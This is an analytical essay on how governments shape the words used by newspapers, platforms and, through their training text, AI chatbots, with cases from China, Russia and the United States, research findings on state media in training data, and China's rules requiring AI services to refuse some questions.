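Chinese editors who depart from the party's account usually risk their jobs rather than prison. In 2006 the authorities suspended *Freezing Point*, a weekly supplement of the *China Youth Daily*, after it ran an essay that criticised how school textbooks describe the Boxer Rebellion. They let it reopen a few weeks later without its editor, Li Datong. The dispute was about an account of history rather than a single phrase, but someone familiar with the *tifa* system would expect the party to control both.

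### Licences and the airlines' blank space

Regulators can make using certain words a condition of doing business, which lets a government influence foreign companies that its propaganda officials can't instruct. China, for example, makes publishers submit maps for approval and has separate rules for AI services. In April 2018, its civil aviation regulator wrote to dozens of foreign airlines and demanded that their websites stop presenting Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau as separate from China. The White House called the demand "Orwellian nonsense".

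Most of the airlines complied, in different ways. Air Canada and Lufthansa listed Taiwan as part of China. The large American carriers removed the country, so passengers saw only "Taipei". This avoided a false or partisan statement about who governs the island, and passengers lost little because a ticket depends on the city and the airport code. Omitting the country would not help someone who asks which government issues passports in Taipei, because the answer has to name that government.

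Russia has used licences against its own press. The newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* stopped publishing in March 2022 after two warnings from Roskomnadzor, which accused it of failing to attach the required "foreign agent" label. In September a Moscow court cancelled its registration on the ground that it had not filed a document. Neither step formally concerned the word "war", although the paper had been one of the ten outlets to receive the February order. A regulator with many rules can punish an outlet for its vocabulary by citing a breach of some other rule.

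### The Gulf of Mexico and the register of names

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14172, which directs US federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and Denali, the highest mountain in North America, "Mount McKinley". The order works through the Board on Geographic Names, which keeps names uniform across the federal government. In 2006, the board had unanimously rejected a proposal to rename the gulf. After the order, the new name went into the board's database, the Geographic Names Information System.

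The order binds only the executive branch, so newspapers, companies and other countries can ignore it. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to change the name in May 2025, but the Senate has not acted on it, and federal statutes still refer to the Gulf of Mexico. In a February 2025 Marquette University poll, 71% of Americans opposed the change.

An official database has more influence than its legal force suggests, because other people build their products on it. A map company that has promised to follow official databases passes on a change without judging it. Google Maps, Apple Maps and Bing Maps all updated their American labels after the database changed. MapQuest kept the old name, so the companies had a choice.

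The order also covers less water than maps imply when they label the whole basin "Gulf of America." It applies only to the US continental shelf out to the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba, which leaves out much of the gulf. When her government sued Google, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, argued that the United States could rename only its own part.

### The Associated Press and the Oval Office

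The Associated Press, an American news agency whose stylebook many other newsrooms follow, announced its policy three days after the order. It accepted "Mount McKinley" because the mountain lies entirely within the United States and the federal government has authority over its name. It kept "Gulf of Mexico", while acknowledging Trump's chosen name, because its customers around the world might not know what "Gulf of America" meant.

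That policy treats the same president's two renamings differently for reasons unrelated to whether editors like him. It preserves clarity for foreign readers and respects a government's control of its own territory. Its weakness is that an editor must first decide whose territory a place is in. Russia calls the occupied Ukrainian city of Bakhmut "Artyomovsk", and an editor who rejects that name because Russia has no authority over the city has taken a position on sovereignty.

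On February 11, 2025, the White House began excluding AP reporters from the Oval Office and other small spaces. Taylor Budowich, the deputy chief of staff, accused the agency of misinformation, treating a name as a factual claim. A federal appeals judge came closer to the truth in a statement about the case (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The judge compared the renaming of the gulf with that of the Cleveland Indians baseball team and Fort Bragg, and called the decision to embrace such changes "at least in part a political choice". Fox News, which had adopted the new name, joined more than 50 news organisations in urging the White House to readmit the AP.

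The AP sued, and in April Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to restore its access on free speech grounds, according to the AP's *AP wins reinstatement to White House events* (2025). In June a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended most of that order during the appeal. The two judges in the majority accepted that officials had excluded the AP because of the name, but thought the president could probably do so because the Oval Office and Air Force One are not generally open to the press. They left the order in force for the East Room, a larger space that usually admits more reporters. The full court let the panel's decision stand in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Lets White House Exclude Associated Press*.

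The court then scheduled oral argument for November 24, 2025, according to a supporting brief from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) and 47 other organisations. The appeal still appears to be pending a year later. For now, a court order protects the AP's access to the East Room but not to the smaller spaces.

The White House has since used the same penalty over coverage rather than vocabulary. Schroeder (2026), in *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access*, reports that the White House barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from its grounds in September 2026. Judge Timothy Kelly restored their access within days and issued a longer order on October 14. Between the two rulings, the administration excluded CNN and Politico from the press pool on trips outside Washington. The pool is the small group that covers the president on behalf of the rest of the press. The big television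 networks briefly stopped all pool coverage in protest, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of them.

These outlets had lost their press passes. Since a 1977 case, *Sherrill v. Knight*, the White House has had to give a journalist reasons and a chance to answer before it withdraws a pass. The AP kept its passes but lost its place in the pool, which the courts have so far protected much less. An American official who wants to punish a news agency for a word therefore has more freedom to exclude it from the pool than from the whole White House.

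The AP kept its wording, and as a result could not do some reporting itself. In April 2025 the White House abolished the press pool's regular slot for independent news agencies, which also affected Bloomberg and Reuters.

### How American newspapers described waterboarding

Officials can also spread a word just by using it. Reporters quote them, and some eventually use the word, or avoid alternatives to it, in their own sentences. In *Torture at Times* (2010), Neal Desai and colleagues at Harvard measured something close to this by counting how many articles about waterboarding in large American newspapers called it torture or implied that it was.

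| Newspaper | From the early 1930s until the CIA's use became news | 2002 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 44 of 54 articles (81.5%) | 2 of 143 (1.4%) |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Not reported | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| *USA Today* | Not reported | None |

The newspapers' wording also depended on who did the waterboarding. The *New York Times* called it torture, or implied that it was, in 28 of 33 articles about its use by other countries, but in only 16 of 208 about its use by the United States. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in 21 of 23 and 9 of 79, respectively.

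Most of the later articles were about the CIA, so the two comparisons overlap, and we can't tell from them whether newspapers became more cautious over time or were more cautious about their own government. The comparisons also don't show that editors obeyed anyone. The *New York Times* replied that defenders of the practice, including senior officials, had begun to deny that it was torture. The paper said it preferred to give readers the facts in such a dispute and let them decide.

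That reply has some force, because "torture" has a legal definition and people who had never argued about waterboarding before 2001 had begun to argue about it. But one party to the argument was the government that had ordered the waterboarding. If a newspaper drops an established word whenever an interested party disputes it, any government can remove the word by disputing it. A newspaper that really wanted to leave the question to its readers would also have had to stop saying "torture" when other governments waterboarded people.

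Some newspapers wrote "harsh interrogation" instead of "torture". The phrase sounds like a compromise between the CIA and its critics, and it kept the papers out of the argument over whether the methods were torture. But Rios and Mischkowski's participants reacted to it much as they did to the CIA's term, "enhanced interrogation", so it may have given the agency most of the same benefit.

The *New York Times* changed its policy in August 2014, more than a decade after the CIA last waterboarded anyone. Its editor, Dean Baquet, announced that it would use "torture" when it knew for sure that interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information. He said that far more was now known about the methods, and that the legal meaning of the word mattered less because the Justice Department was no longer considering prosecutions.

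### Google's different words for different countries

Google has tried to satisfy several governments by giving readers in each country different text. The Intercept reported that in early March 2022, a firm that translated for Google told its contractors to stop using the word "war" for the war in Ukraine in Russian text. They were told to write "extraordinary circumstances" instead, but to keep using "war" in text for other markets. One translator said the instruction covered every Google product translated into Russian, including Gmail and Google Maps.

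An English page about Google's advertising policy referred to the "current war in Ukraine", while the Russian version referred to the "emergency in Ukraine". The Russian version avoided both "war" and the Kremlin's term, "special military operation". "Emergency" is vaguer than either because it doesn't indicate that an army is involved and could also describe a flood.

The vagueness made some of the pages hard to use. One page explained which content could no longer earn advertising money. In The Intercept's translation, the Russian version excluded content that "uses, denies or justifies the current situation". A Russian video maker would have to know what Google meant by "the current situation" to follow the rule.

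Google told The Intercept that it was concerned for the safety of its employees in Russia and that the restriction did not apply to information services such as Search and YouTube. The safety concern is serious because local staff could have faced prosecution under the March 4 law. But Google could have protected them in other ways, such as by announcing, without giving a reason, that it was suspending advertising in Russia. That would have been uninformative but not misleading.

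*Novaya Gazeta* used a more open method while it was still publishing. When the television editor Marina Ovsyannikova interrupted a live news broadcast with an anti-war poster in March 2022, the newspaper printed a picture of the protest with words on the poster blanked out. Readers could see that something was missing and guess why. Google's readers had no such clue unless they compared the Russian page with the English one.

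Some of Google's Russian pages contained both "war" and a euphemism for it. The Intercept suggests that automatic translation may have been responsible, since software did most of the translation and people usually checked only the more sensitive pages. A ban on a word is hard to apply consistently when a machine produces the text and people correct only part of it.

Google Maps handles the gulf in a similar way, though with less at stake. Since February 2025, users in the United States have seen "Gulf of America", users in Mexico have seen "Gulf of Mexico", and users elsewhere have seen both. Each label is recognisable where it appears, and Google can say that it applies one policy everywhere. But the map shows the disagreement only to users outside the two countries whose governments disagree.

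The policy also gives Google little reason to resist further name changes. On August 27, 2026, during a trade war with Canada, Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". Google and Apple relabelled the lake for American users within days.

A reader's location is a reasonable basis for choosing a place name but a much worse one for choosing between "war" and "emergency". A Russian who reads "emergency" may get a different idea of what is happening than one who reads "war", and Russians are the readers their government most wants to have that idea.

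### Double names, common names and the word "terrorist"

Some organisations meet so many naming disputes that they follow standing rules. The United Nations sometimes prints both names. Its English documents use "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" and its Spanish ones "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)", usually with a note that Argentina and the United Kingdom dispute sovereignty. With both names printed, both governments can use the same document and readers can see that a dispute exists. But the double name is clumsy in a long text, and one name still has to come first.

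Whether a place gets a double name also depends on who is represented. The UN commonly uses "Taiwan Province of China", which is Beijing's position, and Taiwan has no vote there to object. The rule treats both sides equally when both are member states, so it's a poor model for disputes between a government and a minority, a prisoner or an unrecognised state.

Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, generally title an article with the name that is most common in reliable, independent English-language sources, whatever the official name is. This gives readers the name they are most likely to recognise. The article on the gulf is still called "Gulf of Mexico", and an analysis in October 2025 found that this name was much more common in the news than "Gulf of America".

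The common-name rule can also lag behind a change that most people come to accept. Ukraine campaigned for years to get the world to write "Kyiv", from Ukrainian, instead of "Kiev", from Russian. The AP switched in 2019 and Wikipedia in September 2020. That a government sought this change is a reason not to treat every official name as an imposition. But a government that persuades or frightens enough newspapers will eventually change which name is common. If Wikipedia's editors had chosen their word for waterboarding by counting American news articles from 2002 to 2008, they would have avoided "torture". Wikipedia's separate guidance on loaded terms in article text advises editors to attribute labels such as "terrorist", and to write about civilian casualties rather than "collateral damage".

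The BBC and Reuters apply a similar rule to "terrorist". BBC journalists should not use the word without attributing it to someone, and the BBC's guidelines recommend more specific words such as "bomber", "gunman" or "kidnapper". Reuters journalists can write about terrorism in general but should not call a particular person, group or event terrorist unless they are quoting someone. Both organisations have audiences that disagree about who deserves the label, and reporters in places where using it could endanger them.

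Journalists usually lose little when they replace "terrorist" with specific words. "Gunmen killed 30 people at a market" gives a reader more information than "terrorists struck a market". Problems arise when journalists use another general word instead. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and killed about 1,200 people, British ministers criticised the BBC for calling the attackers "militants". John Simpson, its world affairs editor, answered that it was not the BBC's job to tell people whom to support and whom to condemn. But "militant" also carries a judgement, and many people heard it as a euphemism. The BBC later stopped using it as the default and more often described Hamas as a group that the British government has banned as a terrorist organisation. Readers can check that the ban exists, and the description attributes the judgement to the government that made it.

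Reuters also had to defend its wording against its own customers. In 2004 the Canadian newspaper chain CanWest was inserting "terrorist" into Reuters articles about Palestinian armed groups and printing them under the Reuters reporters' names. David Schlesinger, Reuters' global managing editor, asked CanWest to remove the bylines from any articles it altered this way, partly because he feared for the reporters' safety. CanWest was free to call the groups terrorist in its own articles, but readers of the altered ones had no way to know that an editor in Canada, not the named reporter, had added the word.

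## How official wording enters a model through its training text

A reader who suspected CanWest of adding "terrorist" to a Reuters article could look up the original. A chatbot's users can't trace its wording this way, because the model learned from a vast number of documents and has no record of which phrase came from which document.

A government can influence a chatbot through its training text without dealing with the company that built it. Officials write a text, many newspapers print it, and websites and apps copy it. Web crawlers collect the copies, and a model trained on them learns to predict the phrasing. Chinese developers must also restrict sensitive content by law, and *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines this duty as a cause of their models' refusals. But the training text can also affect American models, including ones that China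 blocks.

### From the script to the training collection

The first step is well documented in China. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, summarises a study of 11 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. The researchers looked for near-identical articles that at least 10 of 46 newspapers ran on the same day, and checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives. In party newspapers, the share of front-page articles that came from a central script rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. Newspapers also increasingly reprinted the scripts word for word, as one would expect if officials care about exact wording.

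The copies spread well beyond party newspapers. From 2012 to 2019, scripted articles made up about 10% of the headline articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular news portal. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

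Russian state media influence other outlets too. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimated that when a Russian outlet used a quotation after state media had, the state media's use was the cause about a quarter of the time. The figure was about the same for Echo of Moscow, a radio station known for its independence. But a quotation usually keeps its speaker's name, so quoting spreads official wording less thoroughly than reprinting a script does.

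Developers then gather web text in bulk, often starting from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) searched the archive for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found text from 325. Meanwhile, many Western publishers have been blocking crawlers. *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*, an essay by yaqil, cites a study in which the share of news text restricted from crawling rose from 3% in 2023 to 45% in 2024, and notes that the *People's Daily* stayed open.

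Pretraining text usually has no reliable label for who wrote it or on whose orders. For example, a reposted Xinhua article may have lost its byline. A model is also more likely to memorise a passage the more often it appears. Developers commonly delete near-identical documents for this reason, but a fixed phrase remains if it appears in thousands of otherwise different articles.

### What censors remove

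Censorship also affects a model by keeping text out of its training data. When a censor deletes a post or an editor avoids a forbidden phrase, the model has one fewer example of another way to describe the event. The official phrase then becomes more probable even if nobody prints it more often.

Ahmed and colleagues report that Baidu Baike, the largest mainland Chinese alternative to Wikipedia, requires contributors to register under their real names, has reviewers check edits before publication, and requires citations from state media on pages about national leaders and political events. They also describe an earlier study in which Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike and on Chinese Wikipedia. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the words that tend to appear near it. The embeddings from the two encyclopedias differed greatly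 in which adjectives they associated with concepts that the party censors.

Deletion is harder to find than scripting because there is no phrase to search for, and it is also harder to fix. A developer who removed every scripted article from a training collection would still have one in which few mainland writers had criticised the government.

### Six studies of state media and chatbots

The best evidence for the whole route comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published in May. They ran six studies, most of them about China.

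| Study | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, with state-coordinated articles | 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state phrases | The models completed 3–10% of them |
| 3 | Gave an open-weight model extra pretraining on state-scripted news | After 6,400 documents, its Chinese answers were more pro-government than the base model's in nearly 80% of comparisons |
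| 4 and 5 | Put the same questions about China to commercial models in Chinese and English, including questions from real users | Human annotators found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of pairs |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries | Local-language answers were more pro-government where the press was less free |

Only Study 3 shows causation, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed the training text. The first two studies show that a typical collection of training text includes official text and that commercial models have probably learned from it. The remaining three found correlations that fit the theory but could have other explanations.

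The state-coordinated articles in Study 1 were newspaper scripts and items from Xuexi Qiangguo, a party study app. According to the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the researchers cut each of 189.5 million documents into overlapping sequences of five words. They scored how similar these were to the sequences in the official texts, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two texts of equal length score 0.2 if they share roughly a fifth of their sequences, which rarely happens by accident.

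The matching documents were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's site. This ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts documents rather than words, and developers often add Wikipedia separately and repeat it to give it more weight. The variation between topics matters more. Among documents that mention plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee, as many as 24% matched. The text a model learns from is therefore much more official on party institutions than on cooking.

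Study 2 had to be indirect because companies don't publish their training text. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases typical of state media and 1,000 from ordinary web pages, each 20 words long. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing less than about 40% of the characters in the model's ending would make it match the original. The models completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones. Claude Opus completed about 9% of the state phrases and about 2% of the ordinary ones, according to yaqil.

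Solomon Messing, one of the co-authors, reports much higher rates for models from 2026. Part of the increase may come from the method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers let the newer models write up to four times as much and accepted a match anywhere in the completion. A model that can finish a slogan won't necessarily use it when answering a question, and it may have learned the slogan from critics who quoted it.

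### What the pretraining experiment shows

For Study 3, the researchers used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They gave separate copies extra pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three made the answers more favourable to the government. Some of the 80% result therefore comes from training on more Chinese text. But scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest, which is good evidence that the content of the scripts matters.

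In one example, researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, and the original model answered yes. After extra training, the model answered no and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy, according to the research team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The training changed how the model classified China as well as its tone.

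The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in those that share many characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. A model can carry over what it learns about a character in one language to another language that uses it.

The experiment probably overstates how much the same documents would matter in ordinary pretraining. Good Authority warns that recently added text influences a model more, and the researchers added these documents last. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text beforehand. In a current model's training, the same documents would be scattered among far more text, and post-training could then strengthen or weaken their effect.

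### Comparing answers across languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe the government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, without knowing which language each question was asked in. The 75.3% figure comes from these comparisons, so it describes only that model, although yaqil applies it to five. On questions unrelated to China, the annotators' choices were no different from chance, so it is unlikely that GPT-3.5 was just more polite in Chinese.

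In a larger comparison, AI models judged the answers. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, according to Fortune (2026). GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models, including its own, so its judgements weren't independent. The team later repeated the work on newer models with a panel of six judges from several companies, as *Model Audit* explains, and the pattern remained.

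The gap between languages could still come from post-training. Companies may hire different people to score answers in Chinese and in English, and those people may prefer different descriptions of the Chinese government.

In Study 6, the researchers tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that much of the text in that language would come from the local press. They used 6,051 prompts and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, and sometimes slightly less so. Messing reports a very strong correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in a later test with current models and 38 countries, meaning that answers tended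 to be more favourable where the press was less free.

Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways. Some have languages with little online text of any kind, and a model with few sources in Turkmen might depend heavily on a government website even if nobody had censored the alternatives. The Llama experiment makes the cross-national result much more convincing.

This can happen without a government having chatbots in mind. Good Authority says the team has no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models, though it expects them to try. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, thinks some already do. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes her view that state-backed outlets often imitate real news sites mainly to get false claims into AI models.

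### The same sentence in two Chinese scripts

When researchers compare Chinese with English, a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing simplified Chinese characters, which most people in mainland China use, with the traditional characters used by most people in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model can tell them apart because computers store many of the characters under different codes.

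Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including Tibetan independence and the names of 500 political prisoners. They asked each model about each subject ten times in each script, and used 491 ordinary nouns as a control.

In simplified characters, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' language, farming, music and festivals, and ended with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people. In traditional characters, it described surveillance and camps and accused the Chinese government of genocide. The simplified answer omits the camps rather than using a euphemism for them, which is the kind of gap that deletion would produce. The traditional answer is more informative, but it goes beyond plain description by asserting a disputed legal classification in the model's own voice.

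Across all the subjects, the results are more mixed than this pair suggests. The researchers trained a program to tell Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, then used it to test whether the models' answers resembled censored text. When the question was in Chinese, simplified answers looked significantly more censored than traditional ones for four of the seven models. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on ordinary nouns, which censorship can't easily explain. For the two Claude models, the program classified a substantial share of the traditional answers as censored but almost none of the simplified ones.

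Refusals are even harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues counted any significant difference between the scripts as possible evidence of bias, but the models together refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified. If mainland censorship caused the refusals, we would expect more of them in simplified characters. The study is good evidence that the script can change an answer, but weaker evidence that censorship causes the change. The researchers acknowledge that cultural differences, or the amount of training text in each script, could also contribute.

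The researchers also asked questions in English and told the models to answer in Chinese. This reduced the differences for most models but didn't eliminate them, so asking in English only partly helps someone who wants the answer in Chinese. The remaining differences matter most to Chinese speakers abroad, who may avoid mainland news sites and still get some of the same omissions from an American chatbot.

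Having a model write in traditional characters doesn't remove what it learned from mainland text. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, briefly released a model for traditional Chinese. Yaqil recounts that it gave the date of National Day as October 1, the mainland's holiday, and called Xi Jinping "our country's leader". It also reportedly named a Shanghai university and laboratory as its creators, which suggests that some of its training data came from there.

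### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Differences between languages also appear in much newer models. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten pro-Russian and ten matching pro-Ukrainian. He put each statement to each model ten times in each of 112 languages, collecting 67,200 responses.

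For each language he subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from -100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian). Every language scored below zero. Ukrainian scored lowest, at -70.5, and Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic, scored highest, at -27.3. Among those in between, Swedish scored -53.9, Russian -45.0 and Mandarin -42.7.

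Chupilkin then matched languages to countries. Scores leaned more towards Russia where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and where governments gave Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183). He suggests that wartime propaganda in many languages may have entered the training text, but he didn't trace any such text.

Some of the results don't fit that explanation well. If state media in a language were the main influence, Russian should be at or near the pro-Russian end, but the models leaned further towards Russia in Mandarin than in Russian, possibly because exiles, Ukrainians and other critics of the Kremlin also write a lot in Russian. The Sango score may come from poor comprehension. A model that only half understands a statement could give middling scores to both sides, which pulls the balance towards zero and looks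 like sympathy for Russia. Software produced and checked the translations, and nobody independently confirmed that they meant the same thing in every language.

The wording of the statements may also have affected the answers. Of the ten pro-Russian statements, one used "full-scale invasion" and another used "full-scale war". Kremlin officials don't normally use these terms, so in Russian those two statements may have steered the models towards the vocabulary of the Kremlin's critics. Statements that used "special military operation" might have produced different answers.

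### Favourable answers and official words

Most of these studies measured how favourable a model's answer was or how far the model agreed with a statement, not which words it chose. A model can write "detention camps" and still praise Beijing's policy in Xinjiang, or use the government's own term, "vocational education and training centres", in an answer that condemns the policy. The findings make it likely that models pick up official vocabulary along with official opinions, but they don't show how often a model adopts a term it should have attributed.

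Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, looked at wording in a single case. In January 2026 he gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. He asked the model, once in Russian and once in Ukrainian, to translate the statement, analyse it and describe its signatories.

| Subject | Russian answer | Ukrainian answer |
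|---|---|---|
| The signatories | A "quasi-elite" | A "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| What they were doing | "Ideological supervision" | "Normative restraint from below" |
| The document | A "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | A "declaration of conditions of loyalty" |

The two answers largely agreed on the facts, such as who had signed and when. The Russian answer used disparaging terms similar to those Russian state media use for Western-funded groups, while the Ukrainian answer used the vocabulary of Western political science. Neither set of words is mandated, so a list of official terms would have caught none of them.

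Smirnov thinks the training text is the most plausible cause, but also considers different scorers in post-training and deliberate adaptation to each audience. Chance is another possibility, because he ran only one conversation in each language and a model's answers vary from run to run. The order of the questions may have mattered too, because the model produced its Russian or Ukrainian translation before its analysis, and the wording of the translation could have influenced the analysis.

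There are also scattered examples of official phrases in models' answers. Messing spot-checked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and found that its English answers used "whole-process people's democracy", the party's name for China's political system. Because DeepSeek has to satisfy Chinese regulators, the phrase may come from post-training rather than from web text. Yaqil argues that Western models also use the phrase as an ordinary description in Chinese, when they should say that it is an official formulation Xi introduced in 2019. This is a good test of whether a model can attribute a term, but Yaqil doesn't report how often models fail it.

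### Do all governments do this?

Every government influences what people write about it. The blog flyingpenguin objects that the *Nature* paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda also fit American narratives in English-language sources. The history of waterboarding gives this objection some support. A model that learned about the CIA's methods from large American newspapers published between 2002 and 2008 would have been trained on very few articles that called them torture.

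The objection is right that English is not a neutral baseline. When Waight and colleagues find that a Chinese answer is more favourable than an English one, the Chinese answer could be too generous, the English one too harsh, or both. Their method also can't test the United States, because most English speakers live elsewhere and English is the baseline. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' judgements of political figures vary with the developer's region as well as the language of the question, and that the causes are hard to separate.

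Some governments affect models more than others. American officials persuaded many editors to avoid "torture", but they couldn't remove the word from human rights reports, court filings or foreign newspapers. English training text therefore still contains both "torture" and "enhanced interrogation", along with arguments about which is correct. Mainland Chinese text about the camps in Xinjiang contains much less argument over wording, because censors delete one side of it.

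## What models decline to say under censorship

Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their chatbots write, so developers can't rely on what a model learned in pretraining to answer politically sensitive questions. One way to comply is to have the chatbot refuse these questions, so that someone who asks about the camps in Xinjiang gets neither "detention camps" nor "vocational education and training centres". A refusal can't soften a reader's judgement as a euphemism can, but it tells the reader nothing about the camps, and the chatbot may give a false reason for refusing.

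### China's rules for AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the main rules with six other government bodies on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and took effect that August. Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University describe the most relevant articles in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*:

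- Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.
- Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before release.
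- Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection.

The filing requirement works much like a licence. The CAC counted 238 services that completed it in 2024. Authorities reportedly ordered two AI sites to stop operating as early as July 2023 for not meeting the legal requirements, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

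The regulator keeps checking services after their release. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against what it called the abuse of AI technology. Pan and Xu quote its report on the results in Beijing, which praised the developer BaiChuan for dropping questionable sources of training data and said two other companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

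None of the three articles lists words that a model must use or avoid. A company has to guess whether "detention camp" harms the nation's image, much as a Russian editor had to guess whether "war" counted as false information. If a company could lose its service over a wrong guess, refusing to answer may look safer than choosing a word.

### Test questions and required refusal rates

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a technical standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, gives companies more specific guidance. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended but not compulsory. According to its introduction, however, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that needs to file has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

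The standard lists 31 risks. Some of them, such as privacy violations and discrimination, would also appear in a Western company's policy. The first group repeats the political bans in Article 4. An appendix, marked "for reference", describes how to test a service:

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for detecting risky content | 10,000, with weekly updates | None given |
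| Questions that the model must refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of those sampled |
| Questions that the model must not refuse | 500 | It refuses at most 5% of those sampled |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks |

The standard's limit on refusals matters as much as its requirement to refuse. The questions a model must answer have to cover subjects including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused everything about Chinese politics would fail the test. To pass, it has to distinguish ordinary questions about party history from those the standard calls "obviously extreme", and answer the ordinary ones without including any of the political risks.

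The standard doesn't prescribe vocabulary for those answers. Each company compiles its own keyword list, which is for detecting risky content. The closest provision is a clause under which companies should make the "data and expressions" in answers conform better to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The party decides which formulations Chinese newspapers use, so a cautious developer could easily take "mainstream perception" to mean the official phrase. But the clause also covers physics and medicine, and it doesn't mention official phrases.

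It's hard to tell how closely companies follow all this. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, expresses doubt that companies rushing to release new models will heed the standards. In April 2025 China finalised two companion standards, one on pretraining data and one on labelling training examples. By that December, CSET had not found a public copy of either final text.

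### Refusals in 2023 and early 2025

Pan and Xu tested how models answered while most of these rules were new. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nine models each question, in about 100 separate conversations per model. They also asked eight of the models the questions in English.

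These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Year | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models (GPT and Llama) | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

These models are all old now, so the rates are better evidence of how the first Chinese chatbots handled the rules than of what a user would see today.

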